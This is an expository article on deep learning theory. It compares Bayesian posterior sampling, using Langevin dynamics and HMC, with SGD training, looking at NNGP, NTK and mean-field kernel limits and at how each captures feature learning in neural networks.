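# Do Bayesian posteriors sampled by Monte Carlo capture the feature learning of gradient-trained neural networks?

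## What is being compared and what counts as feature learning

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, through layers of simple units called neurons. Adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each neuron responds to the neurons before it, and training changes the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the values their neurons take for a given input are the network's features of that input. Feature learning means that the hidden layers change in response to the task. A network can also fit its examples with almost no feature learning. In that case, the hidden layers stay close to their random starting state, and the fit comes from reweighting the features they already compute.

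Practitioners train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or its variant Adam. Both start from random weights, repeatedly adjust them to lower the error, and stop at one set of weights. Much of deep learning theory instead describes the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over all possible sets of weights, which physicists call a Gibbs ensemble. Results about the posterior apply to trained networks only to the extent that both learn the same features, and their definitions don't guarantee that they do.

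Theorists prefer the posterior because it lets them avoid choosing a training algorithm. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, and add that at low temperature the posterior is a useful proxy for how well an architecture generalises. But a theory of the final distribution does not cover anything that depends on the course of learning, such as the order in which examples arrive, as Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Lecture notes*.

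### From a prior and a loss to a posterior

A Bayesian calculation starts before any data, with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights. Most work on neural networks makes every weight an independent draw from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance σ². Practitioners choose their random starting weights in much the same way. The other ingredient is the loss L(θ), which measures how badly the network with weights θ fits the training examples, summed over all of them. For numerical targets y it is usually half the squared error, ½ Σ (y − f(x))², where f(x) is the network's output. The posterior multiplies the prior by a penalty for bad fit:

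p(θ | data) ∝ exp(−‖θ‖²/2σ²) × exp(−L(θ)/T)

The sign ∝ means that the expression on the right omits a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute that constant for a large network, so practical methods use only ratios or gradients of the expression. To predict, a Bayesian averages the outputs of many networks drawn from the posterior.

The temperature T sets how strongly the loss influences the posterior relative to the prior. Suppose two settings of the weights have equal prior density and losses that differ by 0.1. At T = 1, the one with the lower loss is 1.1 times as probable as the other. At T = 0.01, it is about 22,000 times as probable. At very high T, the data have almost no effect and the posterior approaches the prior. As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability concentrates on the settings with the lowest loss. In a large network these form an enormous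 set, and the prior determines how the probability is spread over it. Training produces a single member of this set, so even a posterior at a temperature close to zero differs from the result of training.

Papers define "temperature" in slightly different ways. When L is the negative log-likelihood (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data), T = 1 corresponds to Bayes' rule, as *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) stresses. Values below 1 give a "cold" posterior and values above 1 a "warm" one. With squared error, T is also the variance of the noise that the model assumes in the targets, so T = 0.01 can give an ordinary posterior for clean data rather than a cold one. Some papers divide the logarithm of the whole posterior by T, including the prior, while the formula above divides only the loss. *A statistical theory of cold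 posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) shows that for Gaussian priors this is equivalent to rescaling σ², so cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.1 is the same as cooling only the loss and cutting the prior variance to a tenth.

### Gradient descent with noise

One way to draw from the posterior looks almost like ordinary training. Write R(θ) = ‖θ‖²/2σ² for the prior penalty and repeat the update

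θ ← θ − η∇[L(θ) + T·R(θ)] + √(2Tη) × noise

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, and η is a small step size. The noise is a new standard Gaussian number for each weight at each step. This method is called Langevin sampling. The gradient of R is θ/σ², so every step shrinks each weight by a fraction ηT/σ², which is known as weight decay. Without the noise, the update is gradient descent with weight decay.

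With the noise, the weights never settle, but their distribution does. Picture a great many copies of the network, each with its own noise, as a cloud of points with density p in the space of weights. Let V = L + T·R. The gradient steps push the cloud downhill, which makes a current −p∇V. The noise spreads points from crowded places to empty ones, which makes a current −T∇p. The cloud stops changing when the two currents cancel everywhere:

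p∇V = −T∇p

The solution is p ∝ exp(−V/T). Since V/T = L/T + R, this is the prior times exp(−L/T), which is the posterior. Helias and colleagues derive the same distribution from the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density changes under drift and noise.

The derivation assumes very small steps, a very long run, and weight decay tied to the noise. If an experimenter sets the decay rate γ and the temperature T separately, the sampled posterior has prior variance T/γ, so lowering the noise at a fixed decay rate also narrows the prior. Many papers call the method SGLD, for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The name originally referred to a version that estimates each gradient from a random subset of the examples, and Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) still use it that way in *From Global to Local*. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*,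 use it for the version with the full gradient.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and mixing

Langevin sampling is a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method, which means it draws samples from a distribution by a long random walk. Its steps are short and partly random, so it crosses a wide region slowly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves faster by giving the weights momentum. Each round draws random velocities, simulates a frictionless particle sliding over the landscape for many small steps, and proposes the particle's final position. An exact simulation would conserve energy, but finite steps make the energy drift slightly. HMC therefore accepts or rejects the proposal with a probability that depends on the drift, which removes the resulting bias. However, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reports that one HMC sample for a modern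 image classifier can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

The guarantees for both methods apply to an infinitely long run. In a finite run, the samples represent the posterior only if the chain mixes, meaning it moves between all the regions that carry probability. The usual check is to start several chains from different places and compute R̂, which compares the variance of their pooled samples with the average variance within each chain. A value near 1 means that each chain covers what all of them cover together, but it doesn't prove that the chains mix, because R̂ cannot detect a region that no chain has found.

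A chain's predictions can pass this test even when its weights fail it. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, about 91% of the predicted probabilities had R̂ below 1.1, while R̂ for some individual weights was very large. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same pattern on a small regression problem, where settings that improved the mixing of the weights made no appreciable difference to the predictions. The predictions may not mix well either. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-analysed the CIFAR-10 samples and found that the accuracy of separate chains on some kinds of corrupted image differed by up to 8%, well beyond the variation within a chain.

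### What SGD and Adam do differently

SGD computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples. The resulting noise depends on the data and the current weights, and it vanishes wherever the network fits every example exactly, whereas Langevin noise has the same size everywhere. Practitioners also add momentum, take large steps and shrink them on a schedule. Adam rescales each weight's step using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as those with large gradients. These changes alter the distribution that an endless run would approach. The more basic difference is that ordinary training stops early, after a fixed budget or when the error on held-out data stops falling. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses the Langevin update throughout and describes it as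 "a naive approximation" of SGD.

### Three questions that often run together

Saying that the posterior behaves like a trained network can mean that the two make the same predictions on new inputs, or that their hidden layers represent inputs in the same way. Any experimental test of either claim depends on whether the sampler reached the posterior.

Agreement in predictions is weak evidence that two networks have similar hidden layers. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that different hidden activations can produce the same output in linear networks with one hidden layer, where the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ transforms the hidden activations but leaves the output unchanged. They could even arrange the hidden activations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant while the network still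 solved its task perfectly. However, the exact solutions with the smallest total squared weight all share the same pattern of similarities between hidden activations, which is completely determined by the data.

Braun and colleagues also found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network towards such task-specific patterns, while requiring robustness to noise in the inputs or low error on new data does not. This suggests that Langevin sampling may favour these patterns too, because it adds noise to the weights at every step and its prior penalises large weights. But a posterior is spread over many solutions, and it need not concentrate near those with the smallest weights.

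Theory gives little assurance that samplers converge to the posterior, though experiments are more encouraging. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the standard convergence proofs for Langevin methods require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with the weights. A linear network with N layers violates this condition once it has two layers, because its squared error is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights. For gradients of this kind, the plain Langevin update provably diverges eventually. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's experiments, the samplers nonetheless recovered known local properties of the posterior in networks of up to about 100 million weights, a success they describe as unexplained.

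Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, are more optimistic about sampling in general. They cite runs on networks of 11 to 73 million weights and report that sampling now takes about as long as training, provided each chain starts from a good point that an optimiser has already found. They also name sufficient exploration of the posterior as a core unsolved problem. The starting point matters for a study of feature learning because a chain that starts at a trained network and stays near it inherits that network's features. A match between the chain's features and the network's would therefore be weak evidence about the posterior as a whole.

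### Measures of feature learning

The commonest measure is the hidden-layer kernel, a table with one entry for each pair of inputs x and x′:

K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ(x) hᵢ(x′)

The sum runs over the N neurons of a layer, and hᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i. An entry is large when the layer responds similarly to the two inputs. For a trained network, feature learning appears as a change in this table between the start and the end of training. A posterior has no start of training, so the comparison is between networks drawn from the prior and from the posterior. Bauer and colleagues compare two tables using centred kernel alignment, which subtracts the means and takes the cosine of the angle between the tables, treated as vectors. A value of 1 means the centred tables differ at most in overall scale.

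Some theories predict a finite network's outputs with a renormalised kernel, which is the fixed kernel of an infinitely wide network, rescaled or reweighted to suit the data. Baglioni and colleagues stress that this kernel is conceptually distinct from the measured one, even though both can predict outputs. A theory that uses a renormalised kernel can therefore predict every output correctly without determining what the hidden layers look like.

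When the experimenter knows the target function, a single number may be enough to track learning. Göring and colleagues use the overlap m, the product of the network's output and the target averaged over inputs. It is 0 for a network that has learned nothing of the target and 1 for one that reproduces it. They treat m as an order parameter, a physics term for a quantity that summarises the collective state of a large system and is typically zero on one side of a phase transition and nonzero on the other. Iron's spontaneous magnetisation, for example, is zero above a critical temperature and nonzero below it. Because m describes only the output, it can rise while the hidden layers stay fixed, so Göring and colleagues also measure specialisation, the alignment of each neuron with the target. Before the transition, the values are all near zero. Afterwards, most stay there, but a few neurons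 align strongly with the target.

Two networks can have the same kernel K but differ in how specialised their neurons are. Rotating the hidden activations, so that each new neuron is a blend of the old ones, leaves every entry of K unchanged but spreads the activity of a few specialised neurons across the whole layer.

### Two weights, worked by hand

The smallest network with a hidden layer has one hidden neuron, with input weight w and output weight a. For the input 1, the hidden activation is w, the output is f = a·w, and the hidden-layer kernel is the single number w². If the target is 1 and the loss is ½(aw − 1)², every point on the curve aw = 1 fits perfectly. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) contains an early analysis of training in such a system, and *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) solves it in greater generality.

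Take gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights obey

da/dt = (1 − aw)·w and dw/dt = (1 − aw)·a

Multiplying the left equation by a and the right one by w gives equal results, so a² − w² never changes. Starting from a = 2 and w = 0.1, it stays at 3.99. Training ends where aw = 1 and a² − w² = 3.99 both hold, which gives a ≈ 2.06 and w ≈ 0.49. Swapping the starting values swaps the final values, giving a ≈ 0.49 and w ≈ 2.06. Both runs start with output 0.2 and end with output 1, but their final hidden-layer kernels are 0.24 and 4.23.

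With unit Gaussian priors on a and w, the posterior concentrates on the curve aw = 1 as T approaches zero, with half of the probability on the branch where both weights are negative. On this curve, u = log|a| = −log|w| and ½(a² + w²) = cosh 2u, so the density of u is proportional to exp(−cosh 2u). This density is symmetric about u = 0, so the median of |w| is 1. Half of the probability has |w| between 0.74 and 1.36, and only 4.5% has |w| below 0.49, the value at which gradient flow stopped.

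Part of that gap arises from comparing a single run with a distribution. If gradient flow starts many times from weights drawn from the prior, its end points also have a median |w| of 1, and half of them fall between 0.84 and 1.20. Even in this case, their spread is close to the posterior's but not equal to it. The spread of the end points comes from the starting points, while the posterior's comes from weighting the solutions themselves.

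With weight decay at rate λ, the difference a² − w² shrinks as exp(−2λt), and gradient flow ends at a = w = √(1 − λ) whatever the initial imbalance. For λ = 0.01, this gives a = w ≈ 0.995.

| Case | a | w | output aw | hidden-layer kernel w² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Gradient flow | 2.06 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Gradient flow from a = 0.1, w = 2 | 0.49 | 2.06 | 1 | 4.23 |
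| Gradient flow with decay 0.01, run to the end | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Posterior as T → 0 (medians of absolute values) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Running to the end takes much longer than fitting the target. From a = 2, w = 0.1, the network fits its target to within 1% after about one unit of time, but weight decay at λ = 0.01 takes about 230 units to reduce the imbalance to 1% of its starting value. If training stops when the loss is low, the weights still depend on where they started. The imbalance follows the same law in larger networks. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives it, with a correction for finite steps, for any pair of weight groups where scaling one up and the other down can leave the output unchanged. The formula closely tracked an image classifier during 100 passes through its training data.

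Mini-batch noise does little to erase the influence of the initial weights. The gradient on any batch is a multiple of (w, a), which is perpendicular to (a, −w), the direction along the curve of solutions. To first order, mini-batch noise therefore cannot move the weights along this curve, whereas Langevin noise can because it acts in all directions.

Langevin noise cannot easily move the chain from one branch to the other. To get from positive to negative weights, the chain must pass near a = w = 0, where the loss is ½. At T = 0.1 this barrier slows the crossing by a factor of about e⁴, or roughly 60, and the chain still crosses. At T = 0.01 the factor is about e⁴⁹, and no feasible run will cross. The failure is harmless here because the two branches have the same outputs and the same kernel, so a chain stuck on one branch still gets everything right except the sign of the weights. In a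 larger network, though, the unreachable region may hold different features.

Weight decay brings a single training run closer to the centre of the posterior when the network has one hidden neuron, but carries it far away when there are a hundred. Let the network have M hidden neurons, f = Σ aₘwₘ, with the same unit priors. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) shows that as M grows, each weight's posterior variance returns to its prior value, and the fit to the data remains only as a covariance of 1/M between the two weights of each neuron. With M = 100, a typical posterior sample has Σ wₘ² near 100. Gradient flow without decay, started from a prior draw, also ends near 100, because tiny changes to so many weights are enough to fit the target. Gradient flow with a little decay, run to the end, finishes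 near 1.

The prior's scale matters as much as the number of neurons. If the prior variance is 1/M rather than 1, the posterior correlation between a neuron's two weights no longer fades as width grows but settles at about 0.62.

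## Very wide networks with fixed features

The wider a network is, the less each neuron has to change to fit a given set of examples. If the width N grows without limit while the number of training examples P stays fixed, the features stop changing, both in the posterior and in gradient training. Both have exact formulas in this limit, so it is the simplest place to compare them. A common argument that the posterior misses feature learning also relies on this limit, where the posterior's features are fixed, unlike those of practical networks.

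### The posterior becomes a Gaussian process

Take a network with one hidden layer and output

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ(x)

where hᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i and aᵢ is its output weight. The factor 1/√N, known as standard scaling, keeps the output at a moderate size as N grows. Under the prior the neurons are independent, so the output is a sum of N small independent terms, and by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian. The same holds jointly for the outputs on any finite list of inputs. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process, and its covariance specifies it completely when the mean is zero:

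K(x, x′) = σ² E[h(x)h(x′)]

E is the average over the random input weights of one neuron, and K is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. Radford Neal derived this limit for one hidden layer in the 1990s. In 2018, groups led by Jaehoon Lee and Alexander Matthews extended it to deep networks, where the same argument applies layer by layer.

With squared error, the factor exp(−L/T) depends on the weights only through the outputs on the P training inputs. The posterior over functions is therefore a Gaussian conditioned on noisy observations, which has a textbook solution:

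mean: k(x)ᵀ(K + T·I)⁻¹y
variance: K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + T·I)⁻¹k(x)

Here K is the P × P matrix of similarities between training inputs, I is the identity matrix, and k(x) lists the similarities between the new input x and each training input. The vector (K + T·I)⁻¹y contains one coefficient for each training example, and the mean prediction is the sum of the similarities in k(x), each multiplied by its coefficient.

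The targets y enter the prediction but not the kernel, so the network's internal representations do not depend on the training target, as Helias and colleagues put it. In a random wide network, the measured hidden-layer kernel lies very close to its average, and the prior probability of any fixed deviation shrinks exponentially with N. Some deviations would help the network fit its examples, but with P and T fixed, the resulting gain in probability stays bounded as N grows. For large N, this gain is too small to offset the exponential decrease, so the posterior keeps the prior's features.

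### Gradient training becomes regression with a different kernel

Gradient flow on the squared error changes the output on any input x according to

df(x)/dt = −Σ_μ Θ(x, x_μ)[f(x_μ) − y_μ], where Θ(x, x′) = Σⱼ ∂f(x)/∂θⱼ · ∂f(x′)/∂θⱼ

The first sum runs over training examples and the second over all weights. Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the output on another. The equation holds for any network, but it is usually of little help because Θ depends on the current weights. *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the kernel varies with the random initialization and changes throughout training.

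Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed in 2018 that both difficulties disappear at infinite width. In standard scaling, the gradient for each output weight is about 1/√N, so the weight moves by about that much. Each move changes the output by about 1/N, and N such changes in the same direction add up to a change of order one. But the activation of any single hidden neuron changes by only about 1/√N. In this lazy regime, the network fits its targets while its features, and with them Θ, stay at their initial values.

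With Θ constant, the equation is linear, and training ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x)ᵀΘ⁻¹(y − f₀)

where f₀ is the network's output before training. Averaged over random starts, f₀ vanishes and the prediction is Θ(x)ᵀΘ⁻¹y. This is the posterior mean at T → 0 with Θ in place of K.

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, proved that many details of training do not affect this end point. Full-batch gradient descent, SGD with a decreasing step size and Newton's method all reach the same outputs from the same initialization. Changing the loss does not change these outputs either, as long as its minimum lies at the targets. Changing the relative learning rates of different layers does change them, because it changes Θ.

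### Same features, different predictions

A small example shows how far the two limits can differ. Take one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Let all inputs have length one, give the weights unit variance, and scale the output so that K(x, x) = 1. For two inputs at an angle φ,

K = [sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ]/π and Θ = K + cos φ · (π − φ)/π

The first part of Θ comes from training the output weights and the second from training the hidden weights. With one training example, whose target is 1, the average prediction as T → 0 is K(φ)/K(0) for the posterior and Θ(φ)/Θ(0) for gradient training.

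| Angle from the training input | Posterior mean (NNGP) | Mean after gradient training (NTK) |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 90° | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 120° | 0.11 | −0.03 |

The influence of the training example fades faster with angle under gradient training than under posterior sampling, even though neither method changes the features. A difference in predictions is therefore not evidence that only one method learns features.

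The variance of the predictions also differs. At 60°, it is 0.63 under the posterior and 0.65 after gradient training from many random starts. If the starting weights come from the prior, the trained networks' variance can never be smaller than the posterior variance, because conditioning a Gaussian on exact data gives the smallest variance that any linear correction of f₀ can reach.

### Training only the last layer

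Roberts and colleagues work out one special case in which gradient descent performs exact Bayesian inference. The hidden layers stay frozen at their random starting values, and only the last layer is trained, with learning rates proportional to the prior variances. The hidden weights then contribute nothing to the NTK, so Θ = K. In the example above, this raises the average prediction at 60° from 0.47 to 0.61.

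The agreement extends beyond the average. Each trained network is now a random function from the prior, f₀, plus the correction k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀), which is a standard way to draw an exact sample from a Gaussian posterior at T → 0. A large collection of such networks therefore reproduces the whole posterior. This training procedure rules out feature learning by design, and it matches the posterior only because the posterior has no feature learning in this limit either.

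### One run that passes through both limits

A single Langevin run ought to look like ordinary training at first and like the posterior eventually. *Learning Curves for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already set the two end points side by side, with noiseless training leading to the NTK and long noisy training to the NNGP kernel. Avidan, Li and Sompolinsky (2023), in *Connecting NTK and NNGP*, which appeared in *Physical Review E* in 2025, worked out the path between them. They start the weights with variance σ₀², give the prior variance σ², and let the width go to infinity at fixed P. The average output at time t is then a sum over past training errors:

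f(x, t) = ∫₀ᵗ D(t, t′, x)ᵀ[y − f(t′)] dt′

The neural dynamical kernel D measures how much a correction made at time t′ still affects the output at time t. Noise and weight decay erase old corrections over a time of about σ²/T. At low temperature, this separates the run into two phases.

In the early phase, t is much smaller than σ²/T and nothing has faded yet, so D equals the NTK at the start of training and the equation reduces to gradient flow. The network fits its training examples in a time of order one.

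In the late phase, the weights keep moving among solutions. The training errors settle at a small constant vector e, just large enough for new corrections to replace those that fade. Avidan and colleagues prove that integrating D over a long past gives K/T. The outputs f on the training set are then Ke/T. Substituting e = y − f and solving for f gives K(K + T·I)⁻¹y, which is the posterior mean. The same substitution gives the posterior mean on new inputs.

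At σ = 1 and T = 0.001, the second phase lasts on the order of a thousand times as long as the first. Ordinary training stops near the end of the first phase, while the weights still depend on their starting values.

Whether the late phase helps depends on the two variances. Avidan and colleagues solved their equations numerically for a task with two classes of CIFAR-10 images. With an S-shaped activation function, a small σ₀ and a large σ, accuracy was 10% better at the end of the late phase than at the end of the early phase. With a large σ₀ and a small σ, it was 12% better at the end of the early phase. A small variance keeps the neurons in the nearly linear part of their activation function, so the network is almost linear. For ReLU networks, the variances do not affect either end point, though they can make the path between them non-monotonic. In fully linear networks, the two kernels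 are proportional, so the average prediction does not change during the late phase.

Even in these very wide networks, the hidden layers depend slightly on the task. To a good approximation, a posterior sample's hidden activations on the training set are those of a random network plus a term (1/√N)vyᵀ, where v holds one random number per neuron and y holds the targets. This term shifts each neuron's activations by a small multiple of the targets. The shifts have an order-one effect on the output because the output weights align with them, but they change the hidden-layer kernel only by about 1/N.

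Avidan and colleagues checked this structure by simulating a ReLU network with one hidden layer. At equilibrium, the leading pattern across examples stayed stable, while the neurons carrying it changed completely over a time of about 1/T. Two posterior samples can therefore have the same representation across the whole layer even if every individual neuron differs. A neuron-by-neuron comparison with a trained network would miss this kind of similarity.

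### How finite networks compare with the limits

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) ran the most systematic early comparison in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*. They trained fully connected networks with 3 layers of 2,048 neurons, and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, with 8 layers of 512 channels. One type of convolutional network flattened its final feature map into a list, and the other averaged it over all positions (pooling). They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 with squared error. The basic runs used SGD with a small constant learning rate and no weight decay, to stay close to the conditions of the theory. For the infinite networks, they computed the NTK and NNGP predictions directly, adjusting a regularisation term that plays the role of T.

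| CIFAR-10 test accuracy (%) | One trained network | Average of 64 networks | NTK | NNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 58.6 |
| Convolutional, flattened | 56.7 | 67.3 | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80.3 | 84.1 | 77.0 | 78.0 |

For the fully connected networks, the kernels beat a single trained network by more than ten points, but averaging 64 networks closes nearly all of the gap. Most of the gap therefore came from random variation due to a single network's starting weights.

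Even individually, the pooled networks do better than either kernel, and their average is about six points ahead of the NNGP kernel. The kernels' fixed features are a plausible reason for the gap, though accuracy alone cannot establish this. Lee and colleagues found more direct evidence by shifting the test images and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. A wide, flattened convolutional network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, as if its filters gave it no advantage. A narrower one with weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly. The infinite-width kernels of flattened networks provably cannot benefit from sharing filters across positions, so the narrower network must have been using its hidden layers in a way that is impossible at infinite width.

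Large learning rates and weight decay, both common in training, also break the match with the kernels, even in wide networks. Weight decay usually added one or two points of accuracy. It pulls the weights towards zero, whereas regularising an NTK regression amounts to penalising their distance from their initial values.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), recomputed the NTK from the current weights during training. According to *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021), their main finding was that the kernel can change rapidly early in training, and that regression with the changed kernel then approximates the network's output well. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), found that the NTK from the start of training falls further behind trained networks as the training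 set grows. This widening gap in accuracy suggests that the trained networks learn something the initial kernel lacks, whereas a fixed gap might be a matter of tuning.

Later work has refined this picture without overturning it. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review from November 2026, still calls the NTK framework "analytically elegant but conceptually limited" because a constant kernel cannot capture feature learning. Researchers now use the measured NTK mostly as a diagnostic, for example to study transfer learning or to choose between architectures. Newer theory uses kernels that adapt to the data, which changes how to interpret a successful kernel prediction.

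### Regression with the kernel measured after training

Researchers can train a network, compute the NTK from its final weights, and use kernel regression with that NTK to predict outputs for new inputs. If the predictions match the network's outputs, the network is equivalent to kernel regression with a learned kernel. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, ran this test using 300 images from two CIFAR-10 classes and a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 neurons, scaled so that its features could change during training. The predictions matched the network's outputs well when it was trained with weight decay, but not when it was trained without it.

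A short calculation shows why weight decay matters. When gradient descent with decay rate λ comes to rest, the pull of the loss balances the decay:

λθ = Σ_μ e_μ∇f(x_μ), with e_μ = y_μ − f(x_μ)

Multiply both sides by ∇f(x). The right-hand side becomes a sum of final NTK entries weighted by the errors. On the left, a ReLU network with k layers of weights and no constant terms satisfies θ·∇f(x) = k·f(x), because scaling all its weights by c scales its output by cᵏ. Solving for the output gives

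f(x) = Θ_final(x)ᵀ(Θ_final + kλ·I)⁻¹y

The same formula holds for the network with two weights. With λ = 0.01, the network ended at a² + w² = 1.98, so the formula gives an output of 1.98/(1.98 + 0.02) = 0.99, which matches the actual output.

This equation holds at any width, however far the features have moved. It follows from the balance at the end of training, so its accuracy does not imply that the features stayed fixed, and it does not explain how they formed. Without weight decay, the equation is not guaranteed to hold. Lauditi and colleagues note that earlier experiments often found a good match during training with substantial feature learning, and that no complete theory explains when to expect one. One sufficient condition is that the kernel settles before the network has learned much of its output, because nearly all of the learning then takes place with the final kernel.

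The posterior satisfies a similar equation. Given the hidden weights, the posterior over the output weights is Gaussian, and the average output is exactly a regression with that network's hidden-layer kernel. Averaging this output over the hidden weights gives the full posterior mean. A trained network and a posterior sample can therefore both pass a test based on these equations while having quite different kernels. An experimenter has to compare the kernels directly to find out whether the two networks learned the same features.

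### Finite posteriors can learn features

The NNGP kernel cannot describe feature learning because features are fixed in the infinite-width limit. The same is true of the NTK, which describes gradient training in that limit. These results don't rule out feature learning in finite networks, whether they are trained by gradient descent or sampled from the posterior.

Roberts and colleagues calculated the first corrections for wide but finite networks. They found that exact Bayesian inference and gradient training both change the hidden representations, but no choice of learning rates makes the two methods agree. Freezing the hidden layers during gradient descent gave perfect agreement at infinite width, but it fails at finite width because the frozen features stay random while the posterior's features change. More generally, the posterior depends only on the distribution of the network's activations,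 whereas the result of gradient training also depends on how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights at the start of training.

The exponential penalty kept the posterior's features in place because P stayed fixed while N grew and the output was scaled by 1/√N. If P grows along with N, or if the output is scaled by 1/N instead, the pressure to fit the data can grow as fast as the penalty, and the posterior's features can move even in a very wide network.

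## Very wide networks scaled so that features move

A small change to the output formula keeps the features moving however wide the network becomes. Instead of dividing the sum over neurons by √N, divide it by N:

f(x) = (1/(γ₀N)) Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ(x)

This scaling is called mean-field scaling, or μP in deep networks. The constant γ₀ sets how strongly the network learns features. A larger γ₀ shrinks the output, so the weights have to change more to reach the same target. As γ₀ goes to zero, the features become fixed.

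At the start of training, the random terms in the sum mostly cancel, and the output is only about 1/√N. To reach a target of 1, the products aᵢhᵢ must average γ₀ across the layer, so a typical neuron has to change by an amount that does not shrink with width. In standard scaling, a change of about 1/√N per neuron is enough. Hidden and output weights receive gradients of similar size, so both layers move. Because each gradient is only about 1/N, the learning rate has to grow in proportion to N, as in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025).

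Lauditi and colleagues get the same effect by multiplying the loss by γ₀²N, which is equivalent to lowering the posterior's temperature from T to T/(γ₀²N). Without this factor, the prior would overwhelm the data as the width grows. Equivalently, multiplying both the output and the targets by γ₀√N gives a posterior in standard scaling at temperature T, but with targets γ₀√N times as large. The features move because fitting these targets requires outputs that a random network would almost never produce. An ordinary Bayesian calculation, with standard scaling, fixed targets and a fixed noise level, does not require such outputs.

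### Two kernels from two orders of limits

Lauditi and colleagues start from a single equation for noisy gradient flow with weight decay and derive two kernels that depend on the data, one for the posterior and one for gradient flow with weight decay. The derivations differ in whether they keep the noise and whether they take time or width to infinity first. The same equation gives the two fixed kernels when γ₀ also goes to zero.

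| Kernel | Limits, in the order taken | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| NNGP | time to infinity, width to infinity, γ₀ to zero | temperature |
| Adaptive posterior kernel | time to infinity, width to infinity | temperature, γ₀ |
| NTK | noise to zero, width to infinity, γ₀ to zero | training time |
| Adaptive NTK | noise to zero, width to infinity, time to infinity | weight decay, γ₀ |

For squared error and a prior variance of 1, the posterior's prediction is

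f(x) = Φ(x)ᵀ(Φ + T·I)⁻¹y

where Φ is the kernel of the last hidden layer after it has adapted to the data. For gradient flow with decay rate λ, the prediction is the formula from the end of training in the previous section, Θ(x)ᵀ(Θ + kλ·I)⁻¹y, where k is the number of layers of weights. The adaptive NTK Θ combines the hidden-layer kernels with similarities between the gradients that flow back through the network. A fair comparison of features therefore sets Φ against the hidden-layer kernel inside Θ, rather than against Θ itself.

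For noisy training with one hidden layer, it matters little whether training time or width is taken to infinity first. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for kinetic mean field Langevin dynamics* that a finite network trained with noise and momentum stays close to its infinite-width limit at all times. Their proof requires the loss to be convex in the distribution of neurons. Squared error meets this condition because the network's output is an average over neurons. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) cites a related bound in which the gap between the finite and infinite networks shrinks as 1/N, uniformly over time, where N is the number of neurons. Without noise, the known bounds typically grow exponentially with training time, according to *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond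 Logarithmic Time* (2025). The noise is therefore likely to matter more in this setting than the order of the limits.

### How the posterior settles on a kernel

In a network with one hidden layer, the posterior concentrates on the kernel Φ that minimises

I(Φ) + (γ₀²/2)·yᵀ(Φ + T·I)⁻¹y

The first term penalizes kernels that are unlikely in a random network. A random network of width N has hidden-layer kernel Φ with probability of about exp(−N·I(Φ)), where I is zero at the NNGP kernel. The second term measures how badly regression with Φ fits the targets. In mean-field scaling, both terms have a factor of N in the exponent, so neither automatically dominates as the width grows. In standard scaling, only the first term has this factor, so the kernel stays at the NNGP kernel in the wide limit.

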